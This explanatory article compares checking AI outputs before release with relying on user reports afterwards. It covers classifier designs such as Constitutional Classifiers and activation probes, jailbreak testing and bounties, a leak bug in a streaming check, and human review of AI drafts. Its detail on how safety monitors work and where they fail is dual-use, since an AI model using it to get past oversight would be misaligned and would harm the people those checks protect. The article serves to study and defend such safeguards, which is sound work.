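# Pre-screening versus post-hoc flagging in the oversight of AI outputs

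## Where an output can be checked, and by whom

Pre-screening and post-hoc flagging are two ways for a company that runs an AI system to deal with harmful or wrong outputs. Under pre-screening, the company checks an output before any user receives it and decides whether to release it. Under post-hoc flagging, the company releases the output and relies on users to report, or flag, it if it is harmful or wrong. The output can be a chatbot's answer, an image, a video or code, and the harm can range from a false statement about a medicine to a sexual image of a real person.

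Both designs are older than generative AI. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) notes that administrators of "moderated" mailing lists have for decades read messages before passing them on, while large social media sites and discussion boards often prefer to publish at once and moderate later. AI companies combine the two. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a "dual-pillar framework" of proactive detection and user reporting in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The practical dispute is over how much to rely on each design, and for which outputs.

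### The path of a chatbot answer

A pharmacology student might ask a chatbot which part of a snake's venom makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists isolated those toxic components while developing captopril, a drug for hypertension. Someone who wants a poison could ask the same question.

A provider can first intervene before the model writes anything. Anthropic guards Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a dangerous biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. If a classifier flags the request, the model never writes the answer. This is a check on the request rather than the output, but the effect on the user is the same, and Anthropic counts both kinds of check together when it reports how often its biology safeguards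 fire.

If the request passes, the model writes an answer. The provider can withhold the whole answer from the student until it passes an output classifier (a model that scores another model's output for a defined kind of harm). This is the simplest form of pre-screening.

Most chatbots show an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. A streaming check runs during that time and can stop the answer partway. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a page for developers on Amazon's cloud service, describes two settings. The first holds each chunk of text until it has been scanned, while the second sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and cuts off the rest of the answer if the scan flags something. Only the first setting is pre-screening, done one chunk at a time, because under the second a user may read a harmful sentence before the scan reaches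 it.

In provider review after release, the provider scans outputs that users have already received, without needing a user report. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists the tools the company uses to find violations: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Staff may then review what these tools flag. Because the user may have already read the output, the provider often acts on the account instead. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts between January and June 2025, and 35,000 appeals. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI also notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

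The student can provide the remaining check by reporting the answer. OpenAI reviews such reports and promises to tell the sender, where appropriate, whether it took action.

### The path of a public post

A public post allows more checks because its creator sees it before everyone else does. In May 2025 TikTok launched AI Alive, a tool that turns a user's photo into a short video. According to TikTok's *Introducing AI Alive* (2025), software reviews the uploaded photo and the written prompt, then reviews the video before the creator sees it. The video is checked again when the creator decides to post it. After that, viewers can report it like any other video.

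Under the strict definition, a check on the video counts as pre-screening only if it happens before the creator sees it, because the creator is also a user. The check at posting happens after the creator has received the video but before the public has, so it can prevent harm to viewers just as pre-screening would.

Sora, a video app that OpenAI closed in April 2026, had checks both before and after a video reached the public feed. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* explains that guardrails checked the user's prompt and then the output, across several frames and a transcript of the audio. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes the later checks. Automated tools scanned everything in the public feed, and anyone who saw a post could report it. Staff followed up these reports and also looked through feed activity for violations that the software had missed. OpenAI described this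 as proactive guardrails where the risks were highest, combined with a reactive "report + takedown" system.

### Before or after, by people or by software

The usual names for this difference in timing come from law. In a 2015 article on how online communities govern themselves, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann distinguished moderation ex ante, which prevents bad behaviour, from moderation ex post, which cleans it up afterwards (Grimmelmann's short summary is The Laboratorium's *The Virtues of Moderation*, 2015). Grimmelmann argues that acting beforehand lets a moderator apply the same rules to all content but makes readers wait. Acting afterwards saves effort, because moderators can look only where someone needs them, but bad content may do damage while it stays up.

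Who checks an output is a separate choice from when it is checked. Grimmelmann's scheme has four dimensions (timing, people or software, openness or secrecy, central or distributed control), and Tran and colleagues stress that these are independent. An output classifier is software that checks an output before it is shown. On several Wikipedia language editions, people check changes beforehand using a system named FlaggedRevs, which keeps showing readers the last approved version of an article until a reviewer has vetted a newcomer's change. Software can also check afterwards, as in OpenAI's scan of the Sora feed, and so can a person, as when a staff member opens a reported conversation.

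Whether companies use software or human reviewers in these roles depends in large part on cost. Software is expensive to set up but very cheap to run on each additional item, whereas a human reviewer takes time over each one. Software also follows rules more rigidly than people do, and when it fails it can fail everywhere at once. At the volume of a popular chatbot, software is cheaper for any check that has to happen before every answer.

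Post-hoc flagging is only one kind of oversight after release. TechTarget's *6 types of AI content moderation and how they work*, a trade-press overview, separates "post-moderation", in which the operator reviews what it has already published, from "reactive moderation", in which users find the problems. Provider review after release comes as late as post-hoc flagging but, like pre-screening, does not depend on complaints. A company may therefore catch many problems after release with little help from its users.

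Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, draw the contrast in moral terms. Prevention works as censorship because it stops objectionable speech from occurring, while punishment works by censuring the speech after it has occurred. Punishment fits AI awkwardly. A platform can suspend the person who wrote a post, and that person may write differently next time. A chatbot's answer is written by a model, so there is no human author to deter, though the provider can retrain the model or suspend the user who asked.

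### What a check can do on a hit

A check that runs before an output is released can block it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes what the developer receives in that case, which is an empty reply marked as a refusal, usually with a label for the policy area, such as cyber or biology.

The provider can also send the request to another model. When Fable 5's biology classifier fires, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic still treats toxicology as dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves good and bad ends, so the student with the venom question might well get an answer from the weaker model. A mistaken hit therefore does less harm than it would if the system blocked the request outright. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that the system blocks some higher-risk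 requests instead of rerouting them.

A third option is to hold the output until a person decides what to do with it. This works for a post, which can wait an hour, but much less well for a live conversation.

The check can stop an answer midway through streaming. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer. But if the developer has set up a fallback model for the streaming request, that model continues from the text already on the screen.

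After release, the provider can remove or correct the output. Removal can be complete or partial. OpenAI could stop all sharing of a Sora video, or filter it out only for teenagers' accounts. Correction suits wrong outputs better than dangerous ones. A Wikipedia editor, for example, can correct a page by restoring an earlier version. A private chatbot answer has no public copy to remove or correct, so the provider would have to send a second message to the same reader, who may have already acted on the first.

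### Counting the errors

A check can take any of these actions on the wrong output. A false positive is a harmless output that a check blocks or removes. A false negative is a harmful output that a check lets through. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the check catches, and precision is the share of blocked or removed outputs that are harmful. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are harmful.

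| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Released | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall here is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The classifier wrongly blocked only 120 of 9,900 harmless outputs, about 1.2%, but those were more than half of everything it blocked. Precision drops further as harm gets rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were harmful, it would catch 8 and wrongly block about 121, for a precision of roughly 6%.

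Lowering the score at which a classifier triggers usually raises recall and reduces precision. Anthropic deliberately made this kind of tradeoff when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew legitimate users would find this frustrating, but thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026, it replaced the classifier with a retrained one that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. That figure includes both warranted and unwarranted fallbacks, so neither precision nor recall can be calculated from it.

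The same measures apply to post-hoc flagging, with users in the classifier's place. A harmful output that nobody reports is a false negative, and a harmless one that the provider removes after a report is a false positive. But a provider that relies on reports alone cannot calculate its recall, because it doesn't know how many harmful outputs went unreported.

### How AI outputs differ from social media posts

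Much of the evidence on both designs comes from social media, and not all of it applies to AI. A social media platform hosts content that other people have made, and it can first check a post when someone uploads it. An AI provider generates the content it checks, so it has access to the request, the partial answer and the finished answer on its own machines, and it can also change the model that writes the answers. OpenAI placed Sora's first layer of defence at creation because, it said, "every post is generated within Sora".

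"Censorship" is a better description of a platform blocking a post than of an AI provider blocking an answer, because blocking a post silences its author. The AI provider is withholding its own product, which may serve the customer badly but doesn't suppress the customer's own words. Tools such as AI Alive fall in between, since the user supplies the photo and the idea and the company's model makes the video.

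AI outputs also differ from public posts in who reads them. Any bystander who sees a public post can report it, but many AI outputs appear in private conversations, where only the person who asked for them can read and report them.

In Britain, a regulator's power to check a chatbot's output can depend on whether users can share it. In January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using the Grok chatbot's account there to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet generally fall under the Act only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the service. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled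 the pictures on its network, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The people in such pictures are also unlikely to see an output that stays in a private chat, so they can report it only after somebody has posted it.

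## The case for checking outputs before release

Supporters of pre-screening argue that some harms cannot be undone. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a weapon, deleting the answer later does not remove what they learned. A correction also does little for a patient who has already followed bad advice. Supporters add that people who ask for dangerous answers will not report receiving them. They also argue that an AI company can check all of its content because it generates that content itself.

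### Harm that removal cannot undo

User reports can prevent only the harm that an output would have caused after its removal. Suppose all harmful outputs are equally harmful, users report half of them, and 90% of the harm from each one has happened by the time the provider removes it. Reporting then prevents half of the remaining 10%, or 5% of the total, while a classifier that catches 80% of harmful outputs before release prevents 80%. Even if users reported every harmful output, the provider could prevent only 10% of the harm, and none if all of it happened on reading.

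When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that monitoring outputs after release can perform better than a real-time check, because it faces fewer limits on computing power and delay, but does not let the company "intervene right away in specific cases". Anthropic therefore added classifiers that block a narrow range of information in real time, at first only about biological weapons.

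Irreversibility is a stronger reason to check outputs before release when a misuser needs the model only briefly. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, one leaked answer does limited damage, and a provider that notices the misuse in the first week could still cut off the user before the project succeeds. The report acknowledges some uncertainty, since a person might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. In that case, review after release would come too late to stop them.

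The first person to read bad advice is often the person it harms. A patient with symptoms of a blood clot may read a reassuring answer and stay at home. The patient would have to know what the answer had missed to report it as wrong.

A user who wanted a dangerous answer has even less reason to report it. In 2025 Anthropic offered outside testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards on most questions in a field. The company hoped to learn of methods that people might otherwise keep secret or sell. It calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a good one would earn about $520 an hour. A provider that relies on post-hoc flagging hopes users will report similar information without being paid, even though they benefit from withholding it.

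This is a good argument against relying on user reports, but it does not rule out other checks after release. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false-positive rate, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not recall against a known set of harmful conversations. Still, the system found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, without needing user reports. Its weakness, which Anthropic acknowledged in 2025, is that the user already has the answer.

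Because an AI provider generates every answer itself, a check before release can also cover all traffic, not only what someone notices. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Such checks can also affect whether a company releases a model to the public at all. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, and says its safeguards keep Fable 5 from giving attackers any such unique ability. If the company is right, the realistic alternative to screening Fable 5 was to keep it from the public. However, Anthropic made that judgement itself and had a commercial interest in a public launch.

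### Turning written rules into a classifier

Constitutional Classifiers is Anthropic's best-documented method for checking answers before release. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which Anthropic has since replaced.

The developers first write a constitution, a plain-language list of the content the system should allow or block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. The list of acceptable content is essential because a classifier that learns only what to block tends to refuse harmless questions on related subjects. A chemistry classifier, for instance, needs to learn that explaining household chemicals or listing common medicines is fine.

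A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests then turns these rules into training examples. It writes questions across all the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals. To add variety, the researchers translate and paraphrase the examples and restyle some to resemble known jailbreaks. They also add harmless material from contractors, which helps reduce false positives.

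Training a check on examples generated from rules suits pre-screening because it does not depend on real users having received harmful answers. A provider can train the check before launching a model, and can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples.

The researchers used the data to train two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful:

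$$p(y=1 \mid t_1,\ldots,t_k)$$

Here $t_1,\ldots,t_k$ are the tokens so far, and $y=1$ means that the full answer is harmful. If the estimate rose above a threshold at any point, the system stopped the answer.

A stop is final, so one mistaken spike in the classifier's estimate of harm can cut off a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues designed the training to account for this. They first trained the classifier on its separate estimate at each token, then gradually shifted to the highest estimate so far, which the system uses to decide whether to stop a live answer.

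Even an accurate classifier depends on the surrounding software to hold back the text. During testing, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. One report that looked like a universal jailbreak resulted from this bug.

The early prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. To improve it, the researchers expanded the list of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They trained the improved version only on rules about chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7%.

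In return, the system cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's automated tests.

### Checking all traffic with a cheap probe

Increasing compute by almost a quarter is expensive when a provider has to do it for every conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this overhead by using very little compute to check most exchanges and more to check the few suspicious ones.

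In the 2025 system, the output classifier scored the answer without the question, but some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. The researchers first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the question and answer together. This caught more jailbreaks but required about 50% more computation than their version of the older design.

To bring the cost down, they added a linear probe as a first stage. As a language model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers, known as activations, which the system normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

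$$z_{\text{probe}} = w \cdot a + b$$

In this formula, $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A higher score means the exchange looks more harmful. The calculation is small because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

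One odd token can briefly raise the probe's score, so the researchers average the score over 16 tokens during training and use a similar running average in deployment. The average usually stays high through a harmful passage, but the effect of an isolated spike fades.

The probe scores every exchange but cannot refuse one alone. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, which the researchers built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores:

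$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives a suspicious score of 2 and the stronger classifier gives a reassuring −3. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, meaning slightly less than even odds that the exchange is harmful. The classifier can therefore outweigh a false alarm from the probe. Combining them also helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a set of past jailbreak attempts, the pair worked better than either alone.

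From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it could not affect the answers users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the probe to a worker who, instead of turning down a request, "escalates it to a manager".

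In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system, testers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

### Compute and refusal rates

Anthropic estimates that the 2026 system adds about 1% to compute use, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The reduction in compute use is clear, but the comparison of refusal rates is less reliable.

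Cunningham and colleagues also give results for their own version of the older design, which they call the "last-generation" system, and for two intermediate designs:

| System | Computing cost relative to last generation | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last generation: separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
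| Probe followed by probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 0.073% figure is much lower than 0.38%, even though both describe a system with separate classifiers for requests and answers. Cunningham and colleagues do not reconcile the two, but they measured refusals on live traffic in the first week after deployment, whereas Sharma and colleagues measured the increase over an unguarded model in 5,000 sampled conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also set the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Sharma and colleagues had allowed their system to add up to 0.5 percentage points of false positives on the longer conversations in that collection.

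The later system also covered all CBRN weapons instead of only chemical ones, but this probably does not explain the lower rate. Sharma and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when they applied their improved method to CBRN rules, well above the 0.38-point increase for chemical weapons alone. Stricter thresholds and different ways of measuring are more likely explanations, though the papers do not show how much each contributed.

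The 2026 system reduced refusals by about a third when measured against 0.073%, not by 87%. Both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The probe's main contribution was therefore to reduce the compute needed for a more robust check enough to run it on everything. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on wrongful refusals and is not enough to determine the system's precision.

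The low rate also comes from a check with a narrow target. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards, which cover broader areas of cybersecurity and biology, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The two rates are not directly comparable because a session can contain many queries. Anthropic had tuned these safeguards to err on the side of blocking, and it later introduced a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

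Providers can exempt some legitimate users from a strict filter. Under its 2025 protections, Anthropic allowed exemptions from particular classifiers for vetted organisations, with continued monitoring. This helps established laboratories more than students or independent researchers, who may have no organisation for Anthropic to vet.

### When a person does the checking

Many organisations use a person instead of a classifier as the last check before an AI's work reaches someone else. The main objection is that reviewers get used to approving what they see. A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues tested this by having doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients.

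PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a study of 20 primary care doctors recruited from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a misspelled medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment) as a stomach bug.

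At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed any given error. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may have made the doctors less watchful. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no significant error, so approving one was usually right. If so, human review could get worse as AI improves, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking. The simulation did not test that prediction directly. Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts are also too few for a precise estimate of how often doctors miss errors, and participants may take less care when no real patient is waiting.

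Human reviewers have done better in other research. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in medical documentation, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. That task may be easier, because a clinician who was at the appointment can compare the note with what they remember. The review also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, since nothing on the page looks wrong. This fits the simulation, where only 5 of the 20 doctors caught the draft that overlooked the child's diabetic emergency.

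Doctors also seem less willing to accept drafts in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, including several live trials. In those trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited almost all of the ones they did use, so the simulation may overstate how often doctors send a draft unchanged. But doctors can edit a draft and still miss its mistake. For each error in the simulation, at least 65% of doctors missed it and no more than 45% sent the draft unchanged, so at least a fifth must have edited the reply and left the error in place.

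Careful review also takes up time that the drafts were supposed to save. The scoping review found inconsistent time savings. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. The analysis found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work. A clinic may then have to choose between approving drafts quickly, which lets errors through, and reviewing them thoroughly, which removes much of the benefit of using AI.

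Supporters of automated pre-screening can reply that a classifier does not tire or become complacent after a thousand good answers. This argument is strong for weapons instructions, where the harmful material is in the answer and developers can describe it in written rules. It is weaker for the child with ketoacidosis, because ordinary advice about a stomach virus breaks no content rule, and a classifier would have to connect the child's symptoms with a diagnosis missing from the draft.

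The low catch rate also has to be compared with what would happen without a review. In the simulation, doctors stopped about a third of the faulty drafts before any patient could have acted on them. Post-hoc flagging would have left patients to find those errors. A parent who received the stomach-bug message could have reported the error only after suspecting that the child had something else.

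## The case for releasing outputs and acting on reports

Supporters of post-hoc flagging argue that, for many errors, the people affected know more than the company does. Someone whose face appears in a fake advert recognises it at once, while a classifier may score it as an ordinary portrait. This isn't true of every error, since a parent would struggle to notice a missed diagnosis. Supporters also argue that filters block a lot of lawful material and that no company can list every harm in advance. They say reports let reviewers spend their time on outputs that somebody has objected to.

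### Mistakes made by filters

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the filters that scanned Facebook and Instagram for any rule violation had taken down a lot of content that they shouldn't have. Meta would now use them only for illegal and high-severity violations, which the company said included terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams (Fortune, 2025). For less severe violations, it would wait for someone to report a post. It would also require more confidence before a filter removed anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

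According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. That means a precision of 80% to 90%. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks. It also does not separate removals that began with a filter from those that began with a user report, so it cannot show how much more accurate Meta is when it waits for reports.

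Meta gave up more than pre-screening, because its systems could also find a post after publication but before anyone reported it. Meta said that mistakes in the United States then fell by half while the prevalence of most violations barely changed. It still proactively hides bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers, evidently because it did not think waiting for reports would protect them well enough.

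The digital-rights group EFF has criticised automated moderation for years, and its 2026 review describes the harm wrongful removals can do. Footage of an atrocity may be evidence of a crime but look much like the propaganda a filter is meant to remove. EFF quotes a 2020 Human Rights Watch warning that nobody can know how much such evidence is disappearing. Filters also tend to do worse in languages with little training data. When Meta announced its change, EFF welcomed the reduced reliance on automated flagging "in theory", along with extra staff for appeals, but condemned the looser hate-speech rules Meta introduced at the same time.

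Meta's error rate is weak evidence about an AI company's classifiers. It is a share of removals, so it cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, which is a share of all queries.

### The legal preference for punishment after publication

Supporters of releasing first can also draw on an old principle about speech. In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone defined liberty of the press as freedom from restraint before publication, but accepted that the law could punish criminal matter afterwards. American lawyers call a government order that stops speech in advance a prior restraint. Punishment after publication may discourage a speaker, but the public can still hear what was said and judge whether the punishment was fair, which a prior restraint prevents.

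American courts allow prior restraints on speech only under strict conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court set them out in *Southeastern Promotions, Ltd. v. Conrad* (1975), a case about a city's refusal to let a company stage the musical *Hair* in a municipal theatre. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the material. Any restraint before the court's review must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. An ordinary output classifier meets none of these conditions. The provider proves nothing about the blocked answer, the block has no time limit, and usually no outside body reviews it.

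The comparison is limited because the First Amendment restricts the government, not a private company that withholds its own product. For AI providers, it supports a policy argument but does not impose a legal rule. The law also allows for emergencies. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* describes Justice Brennan's view, in a case about press coverage of a criminal trial, that a restraint on protected speech might be permissible if publication would cause "virtually certain, direct, and immediate" national harm. Few single chatbot answers would meet that test, even on weapons, because the person asking would still have to do much more to cause such harm. A provider that blocks such answers is applying a much lower threshold of risk than Brennan's.

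### Police patrols and fire alarms

The main theory of oversight by complaint comes from political science. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies: police patrols and fire alarms. On a patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example. With fire alarms, Congress creates procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating Congress's goals and seek a remedy. An AI provider uses the patrol approach when it scans outputs and the alarm approach when it waits for reports.

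A lecture on the theory from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that legislators would prefer alarms because they can concentrate on what their constituents care about while interest groups bear the cost of monitoring. Alarms save a lot of time when people do the checking. If a reviewer needs one minute per output, a million outputs take about 16,700 hours, while 1,000 reported ones take about 17. The argument is weaker when software does the checking, since Anthropic's latest classifiers check every exchange for about 1% more compute. A provider that can check everything with so little extra compute needs alarms mainly for harms that its classifier cannot recognise.

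Pre-screening may miss many violations that a complaint would reveal. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, legislators often state their goals so ambiguously that violations are hard to detect until a third party complains. Company rules have similar gaps. Suppose a chatbot invents a customer service number for an airline, and the number belongs to a retired teacher. A classifier trained on written rules would pass the answer because it contains no forbidden content, but the first customer to call would discover the mistake.

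Later researchers have been more cautious about alarms. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) review research on alarms raised by people with their own interests. They discuss the economist Canice Prendergast's observation that an agency's clients complain when it denies them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. Chatbot users have the same incentives, so their reports will reveal unnecessary refusals more readily than dangerous answers.

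People who report problems may also mislead. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, argue that a legislature can learn from a third party's report only if it knows something about that party's motives. An AI provider often knows very little about why someone flagged an output.

An alarm can also come late. The Congressional Research Service's example of a fire alarm is the 2014 scandal over waiting times at veterans' hospitals. Congress investigated and passed legislation after news organisations and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported the problem, but veterans had already died while waiting for care. The inspector general is an official auditor, so even this alarm depended partly on a patrol.

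### From a report to a correction

A report achieves nothing until the company acts on it. Users report a problem through a form, usually opened with a button beside the output. A useful form lets the user identify the kind of problem and explain it, and attaches both the output and the request that produced it. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that regulators make biased and inconsistent decisions when their political overseers receive information too coarse for the complexity of the subject. A thumbs-down button alone provides similarly coarse information, because a customer who disliked the chatbot's tone and one who reached the retired teacher would send the same signal.

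The company then sorts the reports by urgency, based on how severe the harm could be, how soon it could happen and how many more people might receive the output. A public post that gives a threatened person's address needs attention within minutes. The airline number could wait a few hours, but not a week, because the chatbot may be giving it to other customers.

Grouping duplicate reports stops one problem from filling the queue. This is easy for a public post, since every report points to the same item. Chatbot answers vary in wording, so software has to match the underlying error, such as a wrong phone number. A large group suggests a widespread problem, although it can also come from an organised campaign.

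The company must then review the reports. Meta uses language models to clear some items from its review queues when the company is highly confident that they break no rule, so its staff have more time for the rest. Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections suggests that alarms work best when the recipient can verify them with almost no effort. A reviewer can check the airline's number in a minute, but a report that a chatbot misdescribed a drug interaction may need a pharmacist. A company that cannot afford one will have to guess or leave the report unanswered.

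If the report is right, the company removes or corrects the output. For private chats, it also has to find other conversations that contained the same error and message those users. Some misleading public posts break no rule and need added context instead of removal. When people report a post, Meta now lets them request a community note, an explanation that other users write and rate.

The company should also tell the person who reported the problem what it decided. If it removed a post, the person who posted it needs a reason and a way to appeal, because the report may have been mistaken. People whose reports the company rejects may also want to appeal.

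The last step is to change the filter or the model. Developers can quickly add a rule that blocks the teacher's number, while retraining the model takes longer but may make it less likely to invent numbers. An AI provider gets more from a good report than a social network does, because taking down a user's post deals with that post, while changing the model can prevent the same error in every later conversation.

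Google requires developers who distribute apps through its Play store to follow parts of this process. It announced the rule in October 2023 and, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023), compared it to the reporting system already required for user-generated content. In guidance the next year, Google (2024) told developers that monitoring user feedback was especially important for apps with generative AI.

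Google's current rule, *AI-Generated Content*, requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report or flag offensive content without leaving the app. Developers "should utilize user reports to inform content filtering and moderation", but the rule sets no deadline for reviewing reports and does not mention notice or appeal. It also requires apps to prevent restricted content, such as material that facilitates child abuse, so adding a report button is not enough to comply.

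Google says the policy covers chatbots, image generators and apps that use AI to make voice or video recordings of real people. It exempts apps that only host AI content, apps that only summarise material not generated by AI, and productivity apps that add AI to an existing feature, such as suggested email drafts.

### Who does the work

Critics object that a company relying on reports earns money from its product while users do its safety work for free. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta known for work on online harassment, told Fortune that Meta's decision to wait for user reports before acting on self-harm, bullying and harassment was more worrying than its better-publicised retreat from fact-checking. In a bullying case, the victim may be the one who has to file the report.

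Defenders can answer that users do only a small part of the work. A user spends a few seconds reporting a problem they have already seen, and the company's staff do the rest. Hiring more reviewers would not always help, because a reviewer has no reason to call the airline number. Cameron and Gordon similarly argue that Congress does not abdicate its responsibility merely by letting others raise the alarm.

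This answer is convincing when users can easily spot a harm and reporting it takes little effort. It fails for the retired teacher, who gets the calls but may not have the app with the report button. It is also weak when the harm comes from seeing the output. EFF counts sparing human moderators from horrific material as the main benefit of automation, and a system that relies on reports exposes a user to that material before any moderator sees it.

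The comparison with Congress also fails because the incentives differ. An interest group that watches an agency may have staff and a large stake in the agency's decisions. A customer who has found the right airline number gains almost nothing by reporting the wrong one, though later customers would benefit. Cameron and Gordon describe the same problem among voters, who can free-ride on the few who stay informed. A company can open its reporting form to people without accounts or pay for useful reports, as Anthropic pays for jailbreaks. Both measures shift some of the work or expense back to the company.

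### Letting an AI act, then undoing mistakes

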